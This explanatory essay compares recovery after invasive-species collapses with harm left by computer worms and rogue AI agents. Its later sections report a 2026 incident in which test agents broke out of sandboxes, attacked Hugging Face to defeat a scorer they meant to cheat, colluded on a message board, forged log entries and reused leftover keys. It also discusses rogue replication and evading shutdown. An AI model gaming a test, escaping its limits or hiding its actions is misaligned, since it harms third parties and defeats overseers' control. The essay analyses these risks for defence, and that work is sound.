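The other two cases were more favourable. In *Stream community and ecosystem responses to the boom and bust*, Moore, Herbst and colleagues (2012) followed invertebrates for ten years in a California stream that New Zealand mudsnails had invaded. They studied one site where the mudsnails boomed and collapsed, and a less invaded site upstream. Szydlowski and colleagues report that native grazing invertebrates regained their abundance. With only one site of each kind, though, any other difference between the two stretches could have influenced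 the result.

Szydlowski and colleagues also cite research on giant hogweed, a tall herb that has invaded European grasslands. Ecologists compared 24 sites where it had been present for 11 to 48 years. Hogweed cover was lower at sites invaded earlier. Native plant richness and productivity had fallen early in the invasion but tended to recover by about 30 years after hogweed arrived. In a garden experiment, hogweed grew and survived less well with soil organisms from sites invaded earlier, so a buildup of harmful soil organisms is a likely reason for its decline.

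The 30 years are counted from the hogweed's arrival, not its decline, so the figure can't be compared directly with the nine years for Wisconsin's water plants. It also comes from comparing different sites rather than following the same ones over time.

### Reindeer and lichen

The slowest recovery among these cases is on St Matthew Island, in the Bering Sea. Introduced reindeer multiplied and stripped the island of lichen, their winter food. Almost all of them died in 1964 after a spell of extreme weather. The only male among the few survivors was infertile, and the last animal probably died in the early 1980s, so grazing by survivors can't explain the island's condition since then.

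*Lichen Recovery Following Heavy Grazing by Reindeer Delayed by Climate Warming* (Klein and Shulski, 2009) compares St Matthew Island with nearby Hall Island, which the reindeer never reached. In 1985 St Matthew had 6% as much lichen as similar ground on Hall Island. By 2005, 41 years after the die-off, it had 12%.

These two figures are consistent with very different recovery times. If lichen keeps gaining six percentage points every 20 years, St Matthew will match Hall Island about 290 years after the 2005 survey, which would make the damage practically irreversible. If lichen keeps doubling every 20 years, recovery will take about 60 years, within the lifetimes of some people alive in 2005.

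Full recovery is also hard to predict on Hagemeister Island, another Alaskan island, even with more data. People removed the reindeer in 1993, and the average weight of lichen rose from 504 kilograms per hectare in 2003 to 795 in 2015. *Monitoring recovery of overgrazed lichen communities on Hagemeister Island, southwestern Alaska* fits three growth curves to the measurements. The curves give managers a usable estimate of 34 to 41 years until there is enough lichen for grazing, but their estimates for full recovery range from 71 to 400 years.

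Klein and Shulski think a warmer, drier climate with less fog has slowed lichen regrowth on St Matthew. Hall Island presumably had similar weather, but established lichen may survive conditions in which new lichen grows poorly. If so, the reindeer removed lichen that the present climate can sustain but replace only slowly. The lichens that had returned by 1985 were mostly species that reindeer like less, and moss had taken over much of the bare ground.

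### What happens after deliberate removals

Natural declines are too few to show how often ecosystems recover. There are many more studies of deliberate removals, although the removal itself can affect the outcome. In an early review cited by Szydlowski and colleagues, Jones and Schmitz (2009) found that ecosystems recovered within about a decade of efforts to remove an invader. But recovery times can be measured only where ecosystems recovered, so they don't show how often recovery fails.

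*When does invasive species removal lead to ecological recovery?* (Prior, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reviews 151 studies that removed an invader and then followed the ecosystem. Most had a positive or mixed outcome, but in 31% the ecosystem did not recover or got worse, for instance because other invaders increased. An updated review by much of the same team, *Are ecological systems resilient to invasions?* (Buono, Adams and colleagues, 2018), covers 163 studies and classes 51% as clearly positive, 18% as mixed and 31% as negative or showing no response. The two reviews probably share most of their studies, so their agreement on 31% is not independent confirmation.

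Buono and colleagues also sorted 1,114 comparisons by what researchers measured. For individual populations, such as the abundance of a native plant, 75% of response types improved significantly. For whole communities and ecosystem processes, such as species richness or soil nitrogen, only 18% did. Buono and colleagues suggest that simple ecological systems may be resilient to invaders, while complex ones may not be.

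The gap between 75% and 18% probably exaggerates the difference. Recovery can mean a rise in soil nitrogen at one site and a fall at another, and these changes cancel out when averaged. Studies also needed to last only a year after the removal to be included. A population of small animals can grow a great deal in that time, but a forest's mix of species takes longer to recover. A real difference is still plausible, since a community has recovered only when most of its species have.

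Prior and colleagues found that removing every invader did not make recovery more likely than removing at least 90% of them. This suggests that a natural bust, which often leaves survivors, can bring much of the benefit of an eradication, as long as the decline is large and the survivors stay scarce. But this finding is an average, and cane toads show how an invader could keep doing harm at a small fraction of its peak numbers.

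Sara (2018) describes the same review for Island Conservation, an organisation that works to remove invasive species from islands, but emphasises eradication more strongly. The main argument is that eradication is permanent and ends the need for further control. That is a good reason to prefer eradication on an island, and it is compatible with ecosystems recovering about equally well after either approach while control continues.

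Li and Lv's *How does plant diversity recover after invasive species removal?* describes a three-year experiment, published in 2025, in an abandoned field that Canadian goldenrod had overrun. The researchers removed only the goldenrod from some plots, only the less common invaders from others, and all the invaders from a third group, and left the remaining plots alone. Diversity increased after removal, mainly because the relative abundance of the species already there changed, but also because new species arrived and fewer species died out locally. The species that became more dominant were distantly related to one another and differed in traits, so the community became more varied even where the list of species hardly changed.

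Li and Lv suggest that relative abundance could be an early sign of recovery, but it would have to be calculated without the invader. If goldenrod covers 80% of a plot and four natives cover 5% each, pulling up the goldenrod leaves four equally common species, so the plot looks much more balanced before any native has grown. The four treatments did not include a field that goldenrod had never invaded, so the experiment shows improvement but not how much damage remains.

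### Islands after eradication

Islands have the best record of recovery. Graham, Benkwitt and Jones report in *Species eradication for ecosystem restoration* that people have tried to eradicate invasive species, most often rats, on about 1,000 islands, and that about 88% of attempts succeeded. Nearly 250 animal species have since benefited on more than 180 islands.

The 88% is the success rate for getting rid of the invader. If that means about 880 islands are now free of the targeted species, there is evidence that native animals benefited on only about a fifth of them. Probably nobody checked on many of the others. Graham and colleagues say that monitoring both before and after a rat eradication is relatively rare. The species count also includes some that people reintroduced, so it doesn't measure how often island animals recover unaided.

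The speed of the first clear response varies greatly:

| What responds | Usual time after invasive mammals are gone |
|---|---|
| Gulls and terns | 1–2 years |
| Plant seedlings | 1–3 years |
| Other birds, lizards and native mammals that the invaders ate or competed with | Within 5 years |
| Nutrients that albatrosses, petrels and shearwaters bring to the island's food web | 15 years or more |

Gulls and terns readily settle on new breeding grounds, but albatrosses, petrels and shearwaters tend to return to the place where they hatched. They also take years to mature, so a colony that has disappeared may be slow to re-form. Their droppings fertilise the island, so the soil, the plants and the animals that depend on them may not recover until the birds return.

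Some of these recoveries extend well beyond the species that the invader ate. After people eradicated rats in the Aleutian Islands, life on the shore came to match that of islands that had never had rats. Shorebirds ate more of the invertebrates there, and seaweed cover increased. This is good evidence that a community can recover, because the shore was compared with those islands as well as with its own state some years earlier.

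Other recoveries needed more than an eradication. On Santa Cruz Island in California, invasive pigs gave golden eagles so much food that the eagles multiplied and nearly wiped out the native island fox. The fox population rose from fewer than 100 to more than 1,000, but only after people had removed the pigs, bred foxes in captivity, moved the golden eagles away and brought back bald eagles. On Isla Isabel in Mexico, a native snake became 11 times as abundant after the cats and rats were gone, and it now eats 40% of the hatchlings of boobies, a type of seabird.

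### What makes recovery more likely

The Wisconsin lakes fit the simple model of damage and decay, in which a short boom leaves less damage than a long one. The two lakes where surveys began at the peak recovered less, even though their crayfish began to decline 10 to 15 years earlier. Szydlowski and colleagues suggest this is because crayfish numbers had been high for longer in those lakes, which is probably true. But the evidence is weak because there were only two lakes in each group. Nobody surveyed the plants in the two lakes that recovered less before the peak, so those lakes may always have had fewer plants.

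The length of a boom affects recovery partly because fewer natives survive a long one. Suppose a lake has 1,000 patches of a native plant and crayfish destroy 20% of the remaining patches each year. About 330 are left after five years and about 12 after 20 years. If the number of patches doubles every two years once the crayfish have gone, the plant needs about three years to recover from the five-year boom and 13 from the 20-year boom. A few more years of crayfish could eliminate the last patches, and the plant would then return only if seed or fragments arrived from another lake.

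Recovery may depend on the invader's density as well as on time. Tekiela and Barney found that invasive plants had greater effects where they covered more of the ground. A sparse, patchy invasion leaves gaps where native plants can persist and later supply seed for regrowth.

Prior and colleagues found that recovery was more likely in places with few other invaders and little human disturbance. Swamp eels in the Everglades are one example of how other invaders can hinder recovery. Another is Palmyra Atoll, where invasive coconut palms spread rapidly after people eradicated the rats that had been eating their seedlings. Workers removed more than a million palm seedlings and planted native trees. The effects of disturbance and other invaders are hard to separate because roads, farms and altered rivers also help new invaders arrive. A review of past removals can show that recovery is less common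 in such places, but not which of the two problems a manager should tackle first.

Disturbance can also slow recovery without introducing new species, as the changing climate may have done on St Matthew Island. If so, the invader's disappearance was necessary for recovery but could not restore the conditions in which the original community had formed.

Isolation makes eradication feasible and reinvasion unlikely, but it also keeps native species that have disappeared from returning. Graham and colleagues note that flightless insects, reptiles and birds that fly only short distances have all benefited from reintroduction. Isolation does not always prevent recovery, however. People stocked many naturally fishless mountain lakes with trout, and after the trout were gone, plankton, insects and amphibians often recovered quickly and fully. Presumably they had survived in the lake or nearby, or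 could reach it without a connecting stream.

For a manager, the most useful of these predictors is probably whether the native species are still present, because this is often easier to check than the history of the invasion and suggests what to do. Waiting a few years is reasonable if natives are scattered through the site, but species that have gone won't return on their own if the nearest population can't reach it.

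### How the length of a study affects its conclusion

Short studies can make recovery look rarer than it is. If the Wisconsin surveys had ended in 2011, they would have shown no plant recovery in any of the four lakes where crayfish had declined at some point or were about to. The recovery appeared only in 2020. Many removal studies are much shorter, so some of the 31% that Prior and colleagues count as failures may be recoveries that had barely begun.

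But short studies can also make recovery look more common or more secure than it is. Seedlings often increase within three years of an eradication, long before anyone can tell whether they will become a forest. A study of the Everglades that ended in 2019 could have reported that several native fishes had recovered and missed the arrival of the swamp eels. The invader may also return after the study ends.

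Researchers are more likely to write off slow-growing plants and slow-breeding animals too early, and to declare species that reproduce quickly safe too early. It's hard to say which error is more common. Returning to old study sites after 20 or 30 years would reveal both, and would cost far less than monitoring the sites every year.

### How the choice of measure affects it

Counting only a few native species tends to bias results towards finding recovery, particularly when researchers choose species common enough to analyse. Pintar and colleagues had good statistical reasons to study the most common small fishes and crustaceans, but rare species are the most likely to disappear unnoticed.

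Requiring the whole community to return to its earlier composition can be too strict. Flood and colleagues divided the years before jewelfish arrived into five periods by how people managed the water, and community composition differed significantly between all ten pairs of periods. A marsh that never had jewelfish would therefore often fail to match its own past, so a significant difference after the jewelfish population collapsed is not enough to show lasting damage.

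The Everglades result is stronger than that for two reasons. Before the boom, the community had changed back and forth along much the same path, but the boom moved it in a new direction. And from 2000 to 2011, when jewelfish were present but scarce, the community was statistically indistinguishable from those of two earlier periods, so it could return to an earlier condition, but it had not done so after the bust. Because the community varied so much before the invasion, a fair target for recovery is the whole range of conditions it passed through then.

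## What self-spreading software and AI agents have left behind

Native plants returned to the Wisconsin lakes largely because some had survived the crayfish. People also restore computer systems from what survived, mostly backups and clean copies of software. But damage to a computer system seldom fades unless someone repairs it. A stolen password works until it expires or someone changes it, and a backdoor stays open until someone closes it or scraps the machine. In the simple model of damage and decay, d would depend mostly on how fast people make repairs.

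The best-documented software counterparts of invasive populations are worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, and botnets, networks of infected machines that an attacker controls remotely. AI agents have a much shorter record, and the fullest account of them concerns a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

### Lost data and exposed secrets

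The Witty worm of March 2004 spread and collapsed quickly. Colleen Shannon and David Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, found that it infected about 12,000 computers, most within 45 minutes. It also overwrote random parts of their hard disks. Damaged machines crashed, which helped end the outbreak, but any file the worm had overwritten was lost unless someone had another copy.

A lost file can be restored if a copy survives elsewhere, just as a species that has died out in one lake can be reintroduced from another. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost every copy of the records that controlled access to its network when NotPetya, a destructive program, spread from Ukraine in June 2017. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) recounts that Maersk kept about 150 synchronised copies. NotPetya wiped all but one, which was on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected.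 Maersk rebuilt its network from that copy. Having many copies would have protected the company against separate accidents, but the machines holding them normally shared a network, so one program could wipe nearly all of them.

When secrets leak, the lasting harm comes from the copies that others keep. In September 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned of Shai-Hulud, a worm that had compromised more than 500 packages in npm, a public library of software components. The worm collected developers' access keys and posted them publicly. Much of this harm was reversible because replacing a key makes the stolen copy useless, but a leaked medical history or private message can't be replaced.

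### Openings that later attackers used

Code Red II, a worm that began spreading among Microsoft web servers on 4 August 2001, left a hidden entrance on the machines it infected. Microsoft's patch closed the flaw that had let the worm in but did not remove the entrance. Another worm, Nimda, appeared on 18 September. The CERT Coordination Center, a US security response team, reported in its 2001 advisory *Nimda Worm* that Nimda searched for the entrances Code Red II had left.

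If owners had closed 2% of the remaining backdoors each day, about 40% of those that Code Red II created on its first day would still have been open when Nimda appeared 45 days later. At 5% a day, about 10% would still have been open.

Nimda resembles a secondary invader, but it appeared before the first invader had declined. Code Red II was programmed to stop spreading on 1 October, nearly two weeks after Nimda appeared. A closer ecological comparison is radiata pine, which grew better in soil that lodgepole pine had altered. Nimda also spread by email, through shared folders and through other flaws in web servers, so it would probably have caused a large outbreak even without the existing backdoors. How much they added is uncertain.

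Mirai, a botnet of poorly secured cameras, routers and similar devices, appeared in August 2016. Its main legacy was its code, which one of its creators published about two months later. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) estimated that infections peaked at about 600,000 devices. Restarting a device removed Mirai but didn't change the device's weak password, so the botnet could soon infect it again.

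By the time Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty in 2017, other people had built their own versions. One successor, Aisuru, was still launching record-size attacks in 2025. Brian Krebs (2025), in *DDoS Botnet Aisuru Blankets US ISPs in Record DDoS*, describes one that sent 29.6 terabits of unwanted traffic per second, nearly 50 times as much as Mirai aimed at his website in 2016.

Aisuru also benefited in August 2025, when US authorities took control of Rapper Bot, a competing botnet that also borrowed from Mirai. Robert McMillan (2025) reported in *The Feds Destroyed an Internet Weapon, but Criminals Picked Up the Pieces* that this freed as many as 95,000 devices, and that Aisuru took over more than a quarter of them. As when people clear one weed and another spreads, the authorities had removed the dominant botnet from these devices without making them any harder to infect.

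### AI-written text in training data

AI-written text has changed the data developers use to train new models. Most of this text comes from people using AI as intended, so it was not left behind by an invasion. But a rogue AI population could add to it, and that text would remain after the population was gone.

Early concern was about model collapse, in which models get worse as they learn from the output of earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on encyclopedia text, then trained each new generation on text generated by the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits.

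The result depends on replacing the old text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping the old data and adding to it. In a simple statistical model where the first generation has an error of E, the error after n generations is

replacing the data: nE

keeping all the data: at most about E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten generations, the error is 10E in the first case and at most about 1.55E in the second. However many generations follow, the error in the second case never exceeds about 1.64E. The second case is closer to practice because developers usually keep their older text. Text saved before AI writing became common also serves as a kind of reference site.

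Results from 2025 are mixed but do not support a general prediction of collapse. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on one-third AI-rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text could reach the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on textbook-style AI text did worse. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) showed mathematically that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop larger datasets from improving a model. The quality of the text and the way developers mix it therefore seem to matter more than whether an AI wrote it.

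AI-generated text can also pass unwanted behaviour to models trained on it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave one model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed a stronger preference for owls, although the effect largely disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI says it plans to filter AI-generated training data more strongly, because such data could introduce or reinforce misaligned behaviour. This risk is harder to assess than model collapse, because a model can perform well and still have a harmful tendency.

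### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The attack grew out of an OpenAI test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and away from each other. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any model. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

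METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this figure. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards, powered the rest.

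According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers to their tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents attacked another company, most of them hoping to learn how the scorer worked so they could get around it, but OpenAI had not set up that check.

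### How the attack ended

Defenders did not cause most of the decline. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack until 20 July.

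Because the cause of the collapse is unknown, the collapse is poor evidence that such attacks end on their own. The agents had not reached their goal or run out of things to try. If they had kept running for another day and a half, Hugging Face would have had to remove a much larger group.

An earlier interruption had not lasted. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and in early July they overloaded the internal software service they were using. OpenAI replaced the service on 6 July, which erased the messages, and resumed testing the next day. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents had built a new message board.

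The habit probably survived the erasure of the messages because it was in the research model itself, much as acacia seeds stay in the soil after a stand is cleared. OpenAI found that the model was trained while agents were using the earlier message board, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. But the new service also let agents see each other's activity, and many agents had tasks they could not solve. Those conditions alone might have produced the behaviour. Testing a version of the model trained without any such channel, on the same tasks in a sealed network, would help separate the two explanations.

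### Whether any agents ran elsewhere

The agents were outside OpenAI's control in the sense that they did things OpenAI had tried to prevent. Whether they could have continued after OpenAI decided to stop them depends on where they were running.

The evidence suggests that the models behind the agents ran only on OpenAI's machines, though their commands could do damage elsewhere. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which places the test on OpenAI's infrastructure and describes an outside machine as a "launchpad". OpenAI reports that agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and inside a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud computing company. None of these accounts describes an agent copying its model to another computer. OpenAI does not explicitly rule this out, but activity fell sharply when the runs stopped,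 which is consistent with the models having stayed on OpenAI's machines.

The incident is therefore useful for studying what a large group of uncontrolled agents can leave behind, but of little use for studying whether such a group can survive, because OpenAI could end it by switching off its own machines. The agents were like a plant that spreads into the countryside only while one garden keeps supplying seed.

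### Later agents and the leftovers

The security keys and computer code that the agents had left in OpenAI's systems remained after the agents were switched off. On 19 July, agents based on a different unreleased model, working in a separate test, found the keys and code and used them to regain administrator access.

This is the closest recorded counterpart among AI agents to Nimda's use of Code Red II. The later agents could use the keys without repeating the work that had produced them, even if the first wave was no longer running. The leftovers do not explain all of the renewed trouble, because other agents reached further into OpenAI's systems on the same day by exploiting a publicly known flaw. Wijk and colleagues also mention a later wave that rediscovered the message board and adopted its first users' method for proving who had written a message.

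Counting the active agents on 14 July would not have revealed this risk. It would have been more informative to search for keys, accounts and programs that the agents had left behind.

### Repairs and permanent losses

Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution and advised users to replace theirs. It found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

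OpenAI had more to rebuild. Its agents had reached deep into its research systems, and on 19 July they had read 956 stored secrets. The table combines the main repairs at both companies with what might remain:

| What the agents left or took | Response | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines | Nothing known |
| Stolen credentials | Hugging Face cancelled and replaced them | Copies that no longer work |
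| 22 administrator accounts and 311 storage areas used for messages | OpenAI removed the accounts and disabled the storage areas | Nothing known |
| Compromised research systems | OpenAI began a full rebuild, including a database and storage | Anything the searches missed |
| Behaviour learned in training | OpenAI locked the research model away and stopped work on models derived from it | Similar tendencies in other models |
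| Private code and data | OpenAI preserved and removed files from one outside storage account | Any copies that other people made |

The clearest permanent loss is in the last row. Agents downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's source code. They also put some private data, partly encrypted, in public areas of the site. Deleting a public file does not delete copies people have already made, and it is hard to prove that nobody made any.

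The loss was limited, however. According to the timeline Schneier quotes, the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, which appeared to contain challenges and solutions for hacking tests. If those solutions became widely known, the tests would be less useful for measuring AI models, but their authors could write new tests. The same access to a hospital's records would have done permanent harm.

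Some of the evidence is also missing or unreliable. Wijk and colleagues estimate they had just over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. At least 96 of about 1,300 agent records contained false entries, which agents had created while learning to disguise their actions. The false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful forgeries would have been harder to find.

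Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. In August, Schneier asked why OpenAI was not facing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and argued that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

### Better defences

An attack can also leave its victims harder to attack. Schneier compares the July incident to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center, which warned people about the Nimda worm 13 years later.

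Some of the benefits from July 2026 reach beyond the two companies. OpenAI (2026) reported the previously unknown flaws its agents had found to JFrog, the maker of the software service they had misused. In the release notes for the repaired version, JFrog credits OpenAI with reporting eight separate flaws (Willison, 2026). Everyone who installs that version is protected against them, including organisations that the agents never reached. Anyone who does not install it may be at greater risk than before, because attackers can read the release notes.

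Hugging Face improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead used a downloadable model that they could run themselves, and they now recommend that defenders have one ready before an incident.

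OpenAI has tightened the isolation of its test environments and expanded automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but a past attack is easier to recognise than a new one. The response to an alarm also failed. A monitoring tool had raised one on 27 June, and the staff who investigated traced it to agents using a message board during an ExploitGym test, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

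The new rules address this more directly than better sensors would. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Unannounced drills, in which a harmless test triggers the same alert, would show whether staff follow this rule.

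## Could a rogue AI population that faded leave irreversible harm?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently ran only on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could switch them off. A larger population might spread to computers that its developer did not control, do damage there and then fade. The claim that it could leave irreversible harm rests on four premises:

1. A large rogue AI population could arise.
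2. It could peak and then fade.
3. Some of the harm it did would not depend on how many agents were still running.
4. Some of that harm would be impossible to undo.

The premises are only about what is possible, so they don't establish how likely such harm is. They also have to be true of the same population, and a population weak enough for defenders to defeat might be too weak to cause irreversible harm.

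### Could a large population arise?

In 2025 researchers reported that a downloadable model could copy itself onto a computer it already had access to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed that models could break into poorly defended test servers and install working copies, which then attacked the next server.

A population also has to make copies faster than it loses them, and nobody has shown agents doing this outside a test. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) says that agents have already broken out of their test environments and into other people's systems, and distinguishes this from full escape, in which they would keep running beyond their developer's reach. In October 2026, Sourbut judged that full escape and the infiltration of organisations by AI insiders "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

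In 2026, OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once on a single mathematical problem. If many agents escaped control together, a rogue population could start large instead of growing from one copy. It would still need computers that nobody could promptly switch off.

Small rogue populations may also exist unnoticed. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, has said that it isn't obvious how many rogue AIs there are today, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (2026). His uncertainty isn't evidence that any exist. The premise is plausible but remains a forecast.

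### Could it peak and fade?

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapt a population model from ecology to agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

N is the number of active agents, and τ is the average time an attempt to add more takes. A joint attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds an average of κ new agents per existing agent. Over each interval τ, the population also loses a share μ of its agents, for example because defenders find them or their stolen access expires. The population grows when p(N) is greater than μ/κ and shrinks when it is smaller.

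More agents can search more ways into a system, so the chance of success rises with their number:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents that someone has tested, and β measures how much collaboration helps. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the size at which the population breaks even:

N* = N₀[(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In one example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs a 20% success rate to break even. With β at 0.035, collaboration helps only slightly, so doubling the number of agents cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4%. Even so, a population of more than about 463 would grow, while a smaller one of identical agents would die out. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. It also occurs in animals that need others to find mates or fend off predators.

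These numbers are illustrative, and the threshold is very sensitive to them. If β were twice as large, the threshold would be about 86 agents. Crawley and Tanaka say that OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, so nobody knows where the real threshold is, or whether there is one.

The model assumes that computers and stolen passwords never run short and that the loss rate stays the same, so a population above the threshold grows indefinitely. Changing either assumption can produce a bust. Suppose 2,000 agents are running in the example above, and better defences make agents disappear a quarter faster. The break-even success rate rises from 20% to 25%, which moves the threshold to about 2,900. The population now shrinks, and it shrinks faster as it gets smaller because small groups succeed less often. This effect of size on success also makes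 growth accelerate when the population is above the threshold.

Earlier work concentrated on how such agents might survive. In 2024 METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as Air and colleagues recount. AI companies then gave replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy no longer treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards by early 2026, and OpenAI had moved it to a category that doesn't hold up a release. Both changes came before the July 2026 attack. METR's description remains useful because it implies that a bust would require the agents to run out of resources or fail to evade shutdown.

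A population might shrink greatly without disappearing. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that evolving AI would bring catastrophe, but expects self-replicating AI systems to be very hard to eradicate once loose. Partial eradication would spare the copies that were best at evading it, much as antibiotics spare resistant bacteria. This would happen only if copies differed in ways they passed on to their own copies. Selection would have little effect on identical copies of one model, although agents could pass on different instructions or notes.

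The premise requires only that the population fall far and stay low, which has already happened to computer worms. It is the easiest of the four premises to accept for a population that spreads quickly and clumsily, but it is less certain for agents that can adapt to their pursuers.

### Three populations that vanish

Suppose three rogue populations each consist of 10,000 agents, run for 60 days and then vanish overnight, leaving no copies. They differ only in what they did before vanishing, which lets us separate the effect of their actions from the effect of the collapse.

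| What the agents did | What ends when they vanish | What people can repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used computing power | The drain on computers and electricity | Infected machines | Lost time and money |
| Published secrets and destroyed records | New leaks and deletions | Passwords, and records with a surviving copy | Private facts that others have copied, and records with no copy |
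| Caused deaths or released a pathogen | New attacks | Damaged equipment, and perhaps the outbreak | The deaths, and possibly the pathogen |

The harm from taking computing power is almost entirely a continuing pressure. If each agent occupied hardware that rents for $2 an hour, the owners would lose about $29 million over the 60 days. They could not recover the electricity, but money could make up for most of the loss. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that an efficient self-replicating AI would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. If agents took computing power or electricity from a hospital and patients died, the population would belong in the last row of the table.

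People can clean up some of what AI agents leave behind. Scientific American describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted outside the test's intended scope, such as by leaving behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. People can delete those accounts, but switching off the agents won't make stolen records private again if someone has published them. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, mentions a government in the Asia-Pacific that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. Furze doesn't count that swarm as truly rogue, but what happens to the records doesn't depend on who controlled the agents.

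Deaths are irreversible on any definition, and harm from a pathogen could keep growing after the AI agents were gone. In the simple model of damage and decay, once the invaders are gone, damage can only fall. A disease that spreads from person to person would behave as if the decay rate were negative. If 100 people were infected on the day the agents vanished and each infected person passed the disease to 1.5 others, the tenth round of infections would infect about 5,800 people. Medicine might end the outbreak, but Boudry points out that humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort.

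All three populations rise, peak and vanish in the same way, and one leaves a bill while another leaves an epidemic only because their agents did different things. This result doesn't depend on any fact about invasive species, and it would be the same if the agents were people. If a criminal gang published a hospital's files and then disbanded, the files would still be public.

Even one agent could do irreversible harm by leaking a file or causing a death. Population size affects how likely and how extensive the harm is. If each agent independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a fatal accident, 10,000 agents would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one. But copies of the same model are not independent. They may all avoid a mistake or all make it, so a large population could cause no deaths or many.

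There is a strong case that a rogue AI population could do irreversible harm before fading, by leaking secrets or causing deaths on a limited scale. Publishing a database takes minutes, while surviving a worldwide search takes months or years, so agents could easily manage the first and fail at the second. The same is true of disabling a hospital's computers, which could kill patients. The case is much more speculative for harm that threatens a whole society, because agents capable of designing and releasing a dangerous pathogen might also be capable of outlasting their pursuers.

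### Backups and defenders

With good backups, people could reverse most of the damage to software and records, and probably faster than any of the recoveries in ecology.

But backups can fail. Agents might reach every copy, as NotPetya nearly did at Maersk. They can also make backups unreliable without destroying anything, by quietly altering the records before they are copied. If agents change patients' allergy records for 90 days before a clinic notices, and the clinic keeps its backups for only 30 days, every backup contains changed records, and the clinic may not know which entries to trust.

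Copying makes a leak hard to reverse, because a secret stays exposed as long as one copy survives. If 1,000 people download a leaked file and investigators get 99% of them to delete it, about ten copies remain. If each copy instead had an independent 99% chance of being deleted, the chance that none survived would be about 1 in 23,000.

Boudry is optimistic mainly because defenders learn. When a new computer virus appears, its maker has a temporary advantage, but defenders adapt long before every computer is infected. Boudry calls computer viruses and worms a natural experiment in self-propagating software, which has been loose since the 1980s without bringing down civilisation. This is good evidence against the idea that anything able to copy itself will take over. It is weaker evidence about agents that can find new flaws for themselves, because most of those viruses could only do what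 their makers had programmed.

Learning from attacks makes irreversible harm rarer and smaller, which is a reason to invest in it, but does not make the harm reversible. Defenders learn from an attack after it has happened, so what they learn protects later targets. Even if they ended a rogue population within a week and never suffered another, whatever it had published that week would still be public.

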